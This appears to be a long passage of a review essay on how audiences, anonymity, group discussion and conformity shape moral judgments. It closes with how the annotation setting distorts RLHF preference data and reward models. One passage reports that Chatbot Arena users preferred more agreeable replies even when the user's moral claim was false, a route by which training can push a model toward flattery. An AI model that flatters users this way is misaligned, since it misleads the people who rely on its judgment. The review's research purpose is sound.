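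A virtual observer, who can't form an opinion of anybody, had no detectable effect on people's moral judgments in one experiment. Sterna, Pilarczyk and colleagues (2024), in *You can't judge me!*, put 62 people in virtual reality headsets and gave them written dilemmas, most from Lee's experiment. For half of the dilemmas, a realistic virtual man stood nearby and kept looking at the participant. Among the 57 people with usable recordings, his presence raised arousal, measured through the skin, but didn't detectably change their answers (p = 0.76).

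Sterna and colleagues conclude that a virtual character doesn't make people worry about their reputation, at least if they haven't really interacted with him. They note that an earlier experiment by Mol and colleagues found no effect of a virtual observer on cheating. Their result also counts against the idea that observers influence answers simply by making people nervous. The virtual character did increase people's arousal, but in personal dilemmas higher arousal just before an answer was associated with *accepting* the sacrifice.

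They also argue that their experiment was sensitive enough to detect an effect as large as Lee's, but this is convincing only for a general shift. They had an 80% chance of detecting a general shift with an odds ratio of 0.775. For a shift limited to one type of dilemma, they had the same chance only if the odds ratio was about 0.53. Lee's percentages for personal dilemmas give an odds ratio of about 0.62, which is a weaker effect, so the experiment could have missed it.

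In *Social context during moral decision-making impacts males more than females*, Pilcher and Smith (2024) had 315 students answer dilemmas on their own laptops, seated either in rows facing the front or at round tables facing one another. Other students were always present, but no one was assigned to watch. In "impersonal" dilemmas such as the switch, approval of the sacrifice was 80% in rows and 73% at round tables, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. In personal dilemmas it was 43% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

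Lee and colleagues found the reverse, with an effect that came mainly from the personal dilemmas. The result also conflicts with the prediction that people move towards the popular answer, because most of these students approved of the sacrifice in impersonal dilemmas and those at round tables were less likely to. The seating may not have been a good test of observation. Students at a round table can see the faces opposite them but not the screens, whereas students in rows can often see the screen in front of them. Students also chose one of ten sessions to suit their timetables, so differences between the people in each session could be mistaken for an effect of seating.

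These results don't support a large effect of observers on answers to sacrificial dilemmas. The most direct evidence for one came from 48 people, and the pattern disappeared in a larger sample. Xu and colleagues found a shift in the same direction, but some of it occurred under conditions where reputation can't explain it. Most of the evidence is compatible with either no shift or a shift of a few percentage points towards refusing. However, Bostyn and Roets (2017) found in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* that when observers announce their own opinions, people go along with majorities that refuse the sacrifice but not with majorities that accept it.

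Being watched also doesn't explain the mouse experiment well, since students refused less often than on paper even though an experimenter stayed in the room.

### What people admit in private

Survey researchers have studied privacy for much longer, mostly by asking about behaviour that people find embarrassing. In *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed comparisons between interviews and questionnaires that people fill in themselves. The median estimate of illegal drug use was 30% higher on the questionnaires, so if 10% of people admitted using a drug to an interviewer, about 13% would admit it on a form. People also admitted less with a parent in the room, but a spouse's presence made no clear difference overall.

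The screen itself seems to do little to make people more candid. Richman, Kiesler and colleagues (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of Social Desirability Distortion*, pooled 61 studies and found almost no overall difference between computer and paper questionnaires in how much people distorted their answers to look good. So the gain in candor comes mainly from removing the interviewer, which a paper form also does.

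People who admit more aren't necessarily being more truthful, because some might exaggerate when nobody can challenge them. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) tested this by comparing university graduates' answers about their academic history with the university's records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a website. People on the website reported more unflattering facts than people who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate.

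This is strong evidence that privacy makes people more candid about what they have done, but much weaker evidence about moral judgments. Researchers can check university records to see whether someone failed a course, but they have no such record of whether she really thinks it permissible to push a man off a bridge. Any effect on moral judgments is also probably smaller. People can lose a job for admitting to cocaine use, whereas many may feel no need to hide their answer to a trolley problem, because both answers are respectable.

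### Giving without an audience

Economic games replace reports with choices about real money. In the *dictator game*, one person receives a sum and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger, who has no say. *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1994) describes a version in which not even the experimenter could find out who had given what. About two-thirds of the dictators gave nothing, far more than in ordinary versions of the game.

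That result has not been replicated consistently, so it does not prove that people are generous only for show. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, compared games in which participants were or were not anonymous to the experimenter and found no effect on how they treated each other. Substitutes for an audience, such as pictures of eyes, have also produced inconsistent results, which is why Lee and colleagues used real people. The evidence that real audiences affect behaviour is stronger. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which the presence of other people increased donations and made participants more willing to punish unfairness.

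*What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) studied the motive in a more revealing way. After people had decided how to divide $10 with a stranger, the experimenters offered them $9 to leave the game, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. Someone who cares only about money should keep the $10, and someone who wants the stranger to have a dollar can take $9 and give him one. Leaving makes sense only for someone who would pay to keep the stranger from knowing. About a third of people left. Almost nobody left when the stranger would never find out about the game anyway.

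The gift these people had planned to make in view of the stranger was a poor guide to what they wanted for him. They cared about meeting his expectations, but only while he had some. If they had been indifferent to morality, they would have kept all the money regardless of what he thought.

According to Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025), people often judge public acts of virtue more harshly than private ones because they suspect the person is performing for an audience. This suspicion limits what anyone can gain by doing good in public. Being seen to do good might also make later behaviour worse. Psychologists call it *moral licensing* when someone who has just behaved well goes on to behave less well, and *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) tests the idea that people do this partly because the good deed has already secured their reputation.

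### More candid or less responsible?

Anonymity can make people more open and also more hostile. Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, distinguished a benign form, in which people online reveal fears and secrets that they would hide in person, from a toxic form, in which they insult and threaten others. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of Anonymity, Invisibility, and Lack of Eye-Contact on Toxic Online Disinhibition*, had 142 people discuss a dilemma in pairs by online chat. They separately varied whether partners knew each other's identity, could see each other and had eye contact. Lack of eye contact contributed more to hostile behaviour than anonymity or invisibility did. If that holds more generally, putting raters' real names on their answers would do little to restore whatever restraint people feel face to face.

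A choice can be both candid and irresponsible. Someone who keeps all the money when nobody can find out is showing candidly what she chooses under those conditions, but she may also think it is wrong. If so, her private choice is poor evidence of what she endorses. The reverse can happen in public, where a person may give the answer she believes in only because a witness makes it harder to be selfish.

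An audience can also improve the thinking behind an answer. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluded that people think more self-critically only when they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know its views, they tend to adopt them. Rom's imaginary scholarship panels had obvious preferences, so her participants had more reason to guess what the panel wanted than to think harder about the dilemma.

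The students in Lee's experiment who believed others were watching took 0.6 seconds longer to respond, and they may have spent that time considering the victims or considering how they themselves would look. The CNI model's four versions of each dilemma could help separate these explanations. Someone taking more care should distinguish better between a sacrifice that saves lives and one that achieves almost nothing, while someone who just wants to seem gentle should refuse both.

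Privacy makes people's reports of their past behaviour more accurate, but nobody has shown that it does the same for their moral judgments. The claim that anonymous people answer dilemmas less responsibly has just as little support. Researchers could learn more by having the same people answer some dilemmas anonymously and others to a person they must face afterwards. A week later, the researchers would show participants their answers, without saying which had been anonymous, and ask them privately which ones they still accept. If participants more often reject the answers they gave to the other person, the audience was distorting their judgment. If they reject more of the anonymous ones, they had probably been careless when nobody would ask them to explain themselves.

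## Group discussion and crowds

A silent observer can influence people's answers only through what they imagine the observer thinks of them. In a discussion, people also hear one another's reasons and may have to settle on a single answer. Juries, hospital ethics committees and families with a dying parent all make moral decisions this way.

### Groups that judge together

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, tested 73 people in Munich, in 16 groups of four or five. Participants first read 16 stories alone and rated how acceptable the main character's decision was, from 1 to 7. They then discussed eight of the stories with their group, for three minutes each, and agreed on a rating. Finally, they rated all 16 alone again.

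In every story, the character broke a norm to achieve a larger benefit. Half of the stories were sacrificial dilemmas such as the footbridge. In the others, the character broke the norm by doing nothing. For example, an engineer keeps quiet about an archaeological find because an excavation would stop him from supplying water to a poor city. The researchers used these stories to check whether groups were merely more willing to approve of action.

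The groups' agreed ratings averaged 4.25, compared with 3.99 for the members' first private ratings. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007), and it appeared in both kinds of story. When the members rated the stories alone again, their average returned to its original level. In her doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), Keshmirian concludes that people had agreed to a judgment they "did not necessarily buy into personally".

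A group's consensus can differ from what its members endorse. An ethics committee that records only its agreed verdict might record a view its members would reject in a secret ballot the same day.

However, the evidence for this is about averages, which can stay the same while individual members change their minds. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that the majority's original opinion did not predict members' final ratings, which suggests that the group had not persuaded them.

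To explain why groups accepted more sacrifices than their members did alone, the researchers favored the idea that being in a group eases the stress of approving a norm violation, and that this relief ends with the discussion. If people had wanted to look kind in front of one another, groups should have accepted fewer sacrifices, and if they had heard better arguments, the change should have lasted. The researchers acknowledge that they had not preregistered the stress hypothesis, so they tested it in a second experiment. Seventy people discussed eight of the stories over Zoom and filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each stage.

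| Zoom experiment | Alone | In the group | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceptability rating | 3.87 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Average anxiety score | 40.0 | 36.3 | 32.8 |

The groups were again more utilitarian than their members had been at first, and anxiety fell as predicted. But it fell further when people went back to answering alone. If lower anxiety makes people more utilitarian, these last ratings should have been the most utilitarian, and they weren't. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that the relief carried over from the discussion, but they can't explain why it no longer affected people's judgments. Nobody answered alone all three times, so anxiety may have fallen because participants relaxed as the session went on.

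The return to private views is also less clear in this experiment. The final average of 4.01 lies between the other two and does not differ significantly from either.

For sacrificial dilemmas, the shift was about as large on Zoom as in the laboratory, so a discussion can have this effect even when people aren't in the same room. For the stories about doing nothing, the shift disappeared online. Groups that met in person also reached more varied verdicts than online groups, although private ratings had almost the same distribution in both experiments. One possible reason is that people say less online. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research in which online comments were shorter, sometimes just a few words of agreement.

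These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers had chosen the eight Zoom stories based on their effects in the first experiment. Participants in the laboratory groups also shared the room only with fellow judges, not with anyone their verdict could harm.

### Towards better outcomes or towards the majority

*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used the CNI model to compare the judgments of groups and individuals. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no different in their sensitivity to norms or their reluctance to act. This counts against the stress explanation, because if company made it easier to approve of breaking a norm, sensitivity to norms should have fallen. The result also reflects better on the groups, because a group that pays more attention to consequences should accept more sacrifices that save lives but reject more that achieve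 little. The Munich stories could not show this because the sacrifice in them always brought the larger benefit.

*Compromising on Moral Issues* (Germar, 2025) reported two preregistered studies that found no utilitarian shift. Participants judged ten dilemmas alone, in groups and then alone again. For each dilemma, they rated how acceptable and how morally required the utilitarian and deontological options were. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than individuals did. Germar describes this as agreeing on the least common denominator. People who disagree about which option is required can still agree that both are acceptable. The groups also moved towards their members' majority opinion, and members' later private judgments changed.

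Part of the conflict may arise because Keshmirian and colleagues asked only how acceptable the utilitarian decision was. A group that rated both options a quarter of a point higher would be no more utilitarian, but it would look more utilitarian on their scale. The CNI model result is harder to explain this way, because groups that simply called more acts acceptable should have shown less preference for inaction, and these groups did not.

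The disagreement about lasting change may have a similar source. If discussion raises every rating in one group by half a point and lowers every rating in another by half a point, everyone has changed her mind but the overall average is the same. Germar looked for movement towards each group's own majority, which would reveal these changes. Keshmirian and colleagues relied mainly on the overall average, although they also found that the majority didn't predict final ratings, which counts against this explanation. Their participants also had only 30 seconds for each story in the last round, and some may have repeated a number they remembered.

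A tendency to move towards the majority view can make groups look more or less utilitarian, depending on who is in them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, asked Chinese participants whether they would pull the switch, first alone and then in groups of three friends who met by video and had to agree. The share who would pull it rose from 77% alone to 85% in groups among adolescents, but fell from 45% to 35% among young adults.

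A simple majority vote would produce much of this pattern. If 77% of people favour pulling the switch, the chance that at least two out of three randomly chosen people favour it is

3 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.77³ ≈ 0.87.

The same formula turns the young adults' 45% into 43%. The adolescents' groups were therefore very close to the result expected from voting, and the young adults' groups were somewhat below it. But the published percentages count each group's decision three times, and the young adults' 35% represents 11 of 31 groups. Voting would produce about 13, and a difference of two groups could easily be chance.

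Voting alone can't explain why the Munich groups moved upwards, because they started near the middle of the scale. They did follow their majorities to some extent, as a group whose members mostly leaned towards the utilitarian option beforehand had about three times the odds of giving a higher agreed rating. In a study of 221 people, *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2020) also found that groups were more utilitarian than their average member.

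*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, also reports that norms carry more weight when people judge an act than when they decide what to do. That difference does not explain the conflicting results either, because both studies asked for decisions. Curseu and colleagues found a utilitarian shift, while the young adults in China shifted the other way, if they shifted at all.

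### Following other people's answers

People can influence one another without any discussion. Bostyn and Roets showed participants invented figures about how others had answered and found, as noted earlier, that people follow only majorities that refuse the sacrifice. They thought people might be shifting their answers strategically. That would make sense if disagreeing with people who refuse to kill makes someone look callous, while disagreeing with people who accept a killing is less risky.

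Hennig and Rebholz point out that Bostyn and Roets collected answers only after showing people the majority's view, so they could not observe anyone changing their mind. Hennig and Rebholz plan a new test in which 720 British participants answer both before and after seeing the majority's view.

Other evidence suggests that majorities can sway people in both directions. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had actors give obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines, and participants went along with them in about a third of the trials. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2024) reports a similar experiment with moral dilemmas on Zoom. Some of the 120 participants answered aloud with no other participants in the meeting, and others answered fifth, after four actors who all gave the same answer. These are the results for the four dilemmas about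 direct bodily harm.

| Would it be appropriate to… | Actors said | Agreed without actors | Agreed after actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| shoot a dying sailor so that the crew has enough oxygen? | No | 68% | 57% |
| break the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bombing? | No | 78% | 62% |
| take a healthy patient's organs to save five others? | Yes | 0% | 15% |
| let a daughter be sexually exploited to feed the family? | Yes | 0% | 17% |

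The drop in the first row could be due to chance, but the other three changes were statistically significant. In two of those three, some people accepted an act that nobody accepted without the actors. The sizes of the shifts are hard to compare, since a share that starts at zero can only go up. Still, the results suggest that majorities that accept a sacrifice can influence people.

The experiment included four other dilemmas, but its labels don't fit them well. In one, the answer labeled "utilitarian" is that a clinic director may cut short a woman's dialysis, which would kill her, to spare two patients a few days of nausea.

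Nobody asked these participants for a private answer afterwards, so we can't tell whether their judgments changed or only what they said aloud. Most of the people who went along with Asch's actors later explained that they thought they must have misread the lines, or that they didn't want to be out of step. Only the first reason would lead someone to change her judgment.

Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues cite an experiment by Lisciandra and colleagues (2013) in which people conformed when they answered aloud in company, but not when they read the others' answers on a screen and typed their own. This is some evidence that a screen protects people from group pressure, but other experiments have found conformity on a screen. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory had 363 people rate moral decisions online before and after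 seeing other people's ratings. The participants tended to move towards the group.

Kelly and colleagues (2017) found an effect even when participants were told less. They asked Americans in an online survey to rate how wrong an act was, from 0 to 10. In one story, passengers in a sinking lifeboat sacrifice an injured man. Some participants read that 65 earlier respondents had condemned this, and others read that 65 had found it acceptable. Neither group learned how many people had taken the survey. The average rating was 6.08 in the first group, 4.82 in the second and 5.43 among people who read nothing about earlier answers. The first two groups differed from the third by about the same amount in opposite directions, but only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. A story about a family that eats its dead dog produced a similar gap.

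In a second experiment, Kelly and colleagues added a short argument to the number of people on one side. Reasoned arguments, such as that nobody has the right to decide who goes overboard, moved participants more than emotional outbursts about barbaric murderers did. Participants answered privately, so they had little reason to fear disapproval. They may have treated the number as evidence about a hard question, which is reasonable if the people counted had thought about it, although a count of 65 with no total is very weak evidence.

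### Acting in a crowd

All of these experiments measure what people say is right or what they say they would do. Conformity in these judgments doesn't show whether someone will step in to help a stranger while others stand by. A bystander may be sure that somebody ought to help and still wait for someone else to do it.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students sit in separate rooms and talk over an intercom. The students then heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice was cut off, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané proposed that responsibility is diffused, meaning that each person feels less of it when others could also act. The students could not see one another, so the effect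 does not depend on a physical crowd.

People also hold others less responsible for what they do in a group. In a separate experiment in Keshmirian's thesis, 1,002 participants assigned less punishment to someone who caused a death with others than to someone who caused one alone. This held for intended and accidental deaths, but not for failed attempts to kill. The participants judged from outside the group, so the result doesn't show how responsible the members of a group feel.

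*The Bystander-Effect*, a meta-analysis by Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about 0.35 standard deviations. If 70% of people would help when alone, an effect of this size would mean that roughly 56% would help when others were present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because danger makes it more obvious that someone needs help.

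*Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, with more encouraging results. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and the victim was more likely to get help when more people were present.

Both findings can be true, because one is about each bystander's chance of helping and the other is about the victim's chance of being helped. Suppose a lone bystander would help 60% of the time, but each person in a crowd of five would help only 30% of the time. If the five decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, which is higher than the 60% chance with a lone bystander. The recordings don't show what any of these bystanders would have done alone, or whether those who walked past thought they should have stopped.

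People do not always accurately predict how they will respond to a wrong they witness. In *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (2009), Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues had participants wait in a room with a Black man and a white man, both working for the experimenters. In some sessions, the white man made a racist remark after the Black man stepped out. Participants then chose one of the two men as a partner for a task, and 63% of those who had heard a remark chose the white man. Among people who only read about the scene or watched it on video, 17% predicted they would choose him.

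The gap shows that condemning an act from a distance, even sincerely, is a poor predictor of whether someone will shun the person responsible. It does not show how well people predict whether they would help an injured stranger, because the situation was socially awkward rather than an emergency.

### Likes, shares and outrage

On social media, people judge in front of a crowd that can reward them within seconds. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied the effect of these rewards, using software to identify outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When people's outraged posts received more likes and shares than usual, they tended to express more outrage later. The daily effect was small. Twice as much feedback was associated with about 2% to 3% more outrage on a person's next day of tweeting.

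The same upsetting news might have caused both the popular posts and the later anger. To rule this out, the researchers also ran experiments on a simulated social network where they controlled the feedback. Participants learned to choose outraged posts when these earned more likes, so at least some of the effect comes from the reward.

People can express more outrage without feeling angrier or changing their view of what is wrong. In *Overperception of Moral Outrage in Online Social Networks Inflates Beliefs About Intergroup Hostility* (2023), Brady and colleagues contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted and asked how outraged they had felt. Readers of the posts thought the writers had been angrier than the writers reported. Someone who infers a community's moral views from its posts will therefore tend to overestimate its anger, even if every post was sincere.

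## How the setting enters AI training data

Companies that train AI systems treat people's clicks on a screen as their preferences, much as readers treat angry posts as a measure of how angry the posters are. The clicks may be sincere, but they may also partly reflect the conditions in which people made them.

### From a click to a model's behaviour

Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that his brother has been taking money from their mother's bank account and has begged him to keep quiet. He asks what he should do. To find out which answers people prefer, the company behind the assistant shows a paid annotator this conversation and two replies. Reply A advises the man to tell his mother today, and Reply B advises him to give his brother a week to confess and pay her back. The annotator, who is at home and will never meet the family, reads both replies and clicks on A.

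Her click becomes one entry in a set of *preference data*. The entry records the conversation, the reply she chose and the one she rejected. The company uses many thousands of these entries to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any reply a score, and then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly. Engineers call this procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

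Many reward models use an equation that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, the probability that someone prefers A is

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability gets to 100%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the clicks as well as possible. If 60 out of 100 annotators choose A, the best fit puts A's score about 0.41 above B's, because ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

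The last step can magnify a small gap in scores. Companies usually balance the score against a penalty for moving too far from the assistant's earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical treatment, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If the assistant used to give A and B equally often and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.41 would make it give A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of the annotators preferred B.

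### A term for the setting

Now imagine that the annotators answer at the family's kitchen table, with the brother sitting across from them. Some of them might find it harder to recommend exposing him. A *setting term*, d_s, can represent this:

P(A over B in setting s) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + d_s).

As an invented example, the term could be zero on the screen and −0.6 at the table. The sum inside the brackets at the table would then be 0.41 − 0.6 = −0.19, so about 45% of people would prefer A there, compared with 60% on the screen. If the company kept only the majority's choice, the two settings would produce opposite labels for the same conversation. With the same penalty as before, an assistant trained on the kitchen-table scores would choose A about one time in eight.

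The risk is greatest on questions where people already disagree, because the same term would have little effect when most people agree. It would lower a 95% majority to 91%, and overturning that majority would take a term of almost −3.

The setting term has to depend on what the replies say. The company could cancel a preference for whichever reply came first by showing the replies in random order, but a reluctance to expose someone in the room counts against reply A wherever it appears. A setting term can also reverse the majority however many people answer, which random clicking would not do in a large enough group. If a fifth of the annotators clicked at random, support for A would fall from 60% to 58%. Random clicks pull the result towards 50% but not past it, so a large enough group would still prefer A.

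The company can't work out the setting term from screen answers alone, because those answers reveal only the sum of the reward gap and the setting term. The three combinations below predict the same clicks.

| Reward gap, r(A) − r(B) | Setting term on the screen | Share choosing A on the screen | Share choosing A without the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.01 | −0.6 | 60% | 73% |
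| −0.19 | +0.6 | 60% | 45% |

A moral judgment given on a screen combines the person's view with the effect of the setting. Collecting a million more such judgments would measure that combination more precisely but wouldn't separate its parts. Collecting answers in person as well would show how much the effects of the two settings differ. Somebody would still have to decide which setting to treat as having no effect, and statistics can't settle that because it depends on which setting's answers should have authority.

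### Changing only the format

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) gives an example of a setting term. In this randomised experiment, half of 106 people recruited online read an AI model's replies, and the other half heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. About nine people rated each reply in each format. The same reply had the higher average rating in both formats in 53 of 100 pairs, where chance would produce about 50.

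The effect of hearing the replies varied from pair to pair by more than chance would explain, with no overall shift in one direction. The winner changed 68% of the time when the user's prompt made sense only with the previous message, compared with 35% when the prompt stood on its own. A single number for d_s is therefore too simple, and a correction that works for one pair may be wrong for another.

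The 47 reversals overstate the effect of the format, because with nine raters per reply, two groups who both read the text would also disagree about some close pairs. We would need to know how many such disagreements to expect. The researchers had removed anything offensive or distressing, so few of these conversations raised a moral question.

Even the layout of a labelling task can affect a model trained on the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators labelled hate speech and offensive language using five versions of the same task. The share of posts they labelled as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions. Models trained separately on the five sets of labels also differed in their predictions. Replacing the annotators with AI models would not avoid the problem, because the labels that language models give also depend on the task's design (*Reliable but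 Design-Sensitive*, 2026).

### Who answers, and in what role

The best-known preference datasets differ in who answered and what researchers asked them to do. For HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic asked paid workers to choose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Anthropic largely let them "use their own intuitions" about what counts as helpful or harmful, according to a passage quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare replies from two models. The PRISM dataset has 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models, with ratings from those same people.

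*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked replies. A data-labelling company paid them $28 to $90 an hour, and their instructions were to rely only on their own opinions. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's CoVal, which contains public input on how models should behave, including on requests that divide people.

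| Dataset | Who answers | Task |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing a user | Choose the more helpful reply |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | Vote for one of two models' replies |
| PRISM | People who held the conversation | Rate replies from 1 to 100 |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | Rank four replies by personal opinion |
| CoVal | Members of the public | Give input on how a model should respond |

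Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) note in *Label from Somewhere* that PRISM and Community Alignment also record facts about the annotators, such as age, gender and nationality. These facts describe the annotators, not the conditions in which they answered. Everybody answered on a screen, so a column recording whether they answered in person would have the same entry in every row. No statistical method could therefore estimate the effect of answering in person from these datasets, even if a company pooled them all.

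The differences in role may matter, but paid workers playing a user in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable reply as often as real users did in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI model to grade how strongly replies agreed with the user in these two datasets and in Community Alignment. When one reply agreed more than the other, annotators preferred it 59% of the time in HH-RLHF, 59% in Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

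That similarity disappears when the user has made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader considered false. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. The gap was only 3 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment the less agreeable reply led by 2 points. Real users may like hearing that they are right about a quarrel with a friend, whereas someone playing a user has no real quarrel. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that annotators interpreted their roles differently. But the conversations, replies and people differed as well, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the setting. A cleaner test would give the same pairs of replies to people under all three sets of instructions.

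Broukhim and colleagues took harmless conversations from PRISM and compared the ratings people gave to replies in their own conversations with the ratings given by outsiders who only read them. The two groups' average ratings were within half a point of each other, out of 100. So judging someone else's conversation need not shift average ratings, at least when little is at stake.

### Answers without a settled preference

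The equation with d_s assumes that people already have a preference, which the setting then distorts. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no such preference. The paper draws on two ideas from the social sciences. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies because somebody asked. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

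Being face to face with the people a reply concerns should affect someone who has no view about the reply differently from someone who constructs a view on the spot. It may give the first person a view for the first time. For the second, it changes what comes to mind, so she can be sincere both on screen and in person even if her answers differ.

Ghafouri and colleagues found extreme cases in real data. One PRISM participant rated the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Other cases came from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. One rater gave the maximum score of 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to a differently worded version. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more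 than 30 points.

A single researcher judged whether the prompts in each pair were equivalent. In one pair, a "security researcher" wants to find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them" in one prompt, and a student of penetration testing asks for detailed steps in the other. An annotator could reasonably find the student's request either more or less worrying.

In the result most relevant to training, filtering out inconsistent annotators reportedly flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Both figures appear too high, based on the appendix. It describes a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random for each prompt and took a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 labels, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. If the simulation covered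 all 150 prompts, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed 11% of the labels. The published 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 labels, or 18.7%.

The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points, which is still a large change to make by choosing whose answers to keep.

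The more consistent annotators also saw more harm. If that is right, the inconsistency won't simply average out. But the measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, and doesn't use repeated answers to the same prompt. Someone who rates a trivial privacy request at 5 and a grave one at 90 looks inconsistent, even if she carefully applies a single standard. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could therefore remove some of those who best distinguish between minor and serious harms. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a company couldn't solve the problem by choosing annotators with particular traits.

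### The same question on another day

Repeating identical questions gives a better measure of instability. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they would live after the transplant and how much alcohol they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the details in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

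On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight differences favoured the same patient. Two answers to the same question can differ more often than that. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, any two of her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). So if 30% of people answered a hard kidney case differently in person than on a screen, that would not show that the setting had any effect, because just as many might change their answers if asked twice on a screen.

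Instability also limits what a model can learn. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each person's choices. One based on the Bradley–Terry equation had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict random choices. The researchers also defined stability partly by whether models trained on different sessions agreed, so the higher error for the unstable group is less surprising. Predictions for that group also tended to get worse the longer after training they were made.

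Some of the change followed a pattern. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have grown tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A company would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from changes caused by clearer priorities, but it can't tell which is which from the clicks alone.

Asking people why they chose as they did is one way to tell firm choices from doubtful ones. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), an interviewer talked online with 20 members of the public about who should receive a kidney. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. Six lacked confidence in some of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. An annotation task that offers only "Patient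 A" and "Patient B" would record a doubtful choice as if it were a firm one. The interview also changed the setting, since participants had to explain themselves to another person. No comparison group spent the same time thinking alone, so we can't tell whether the interviewer made any difference.

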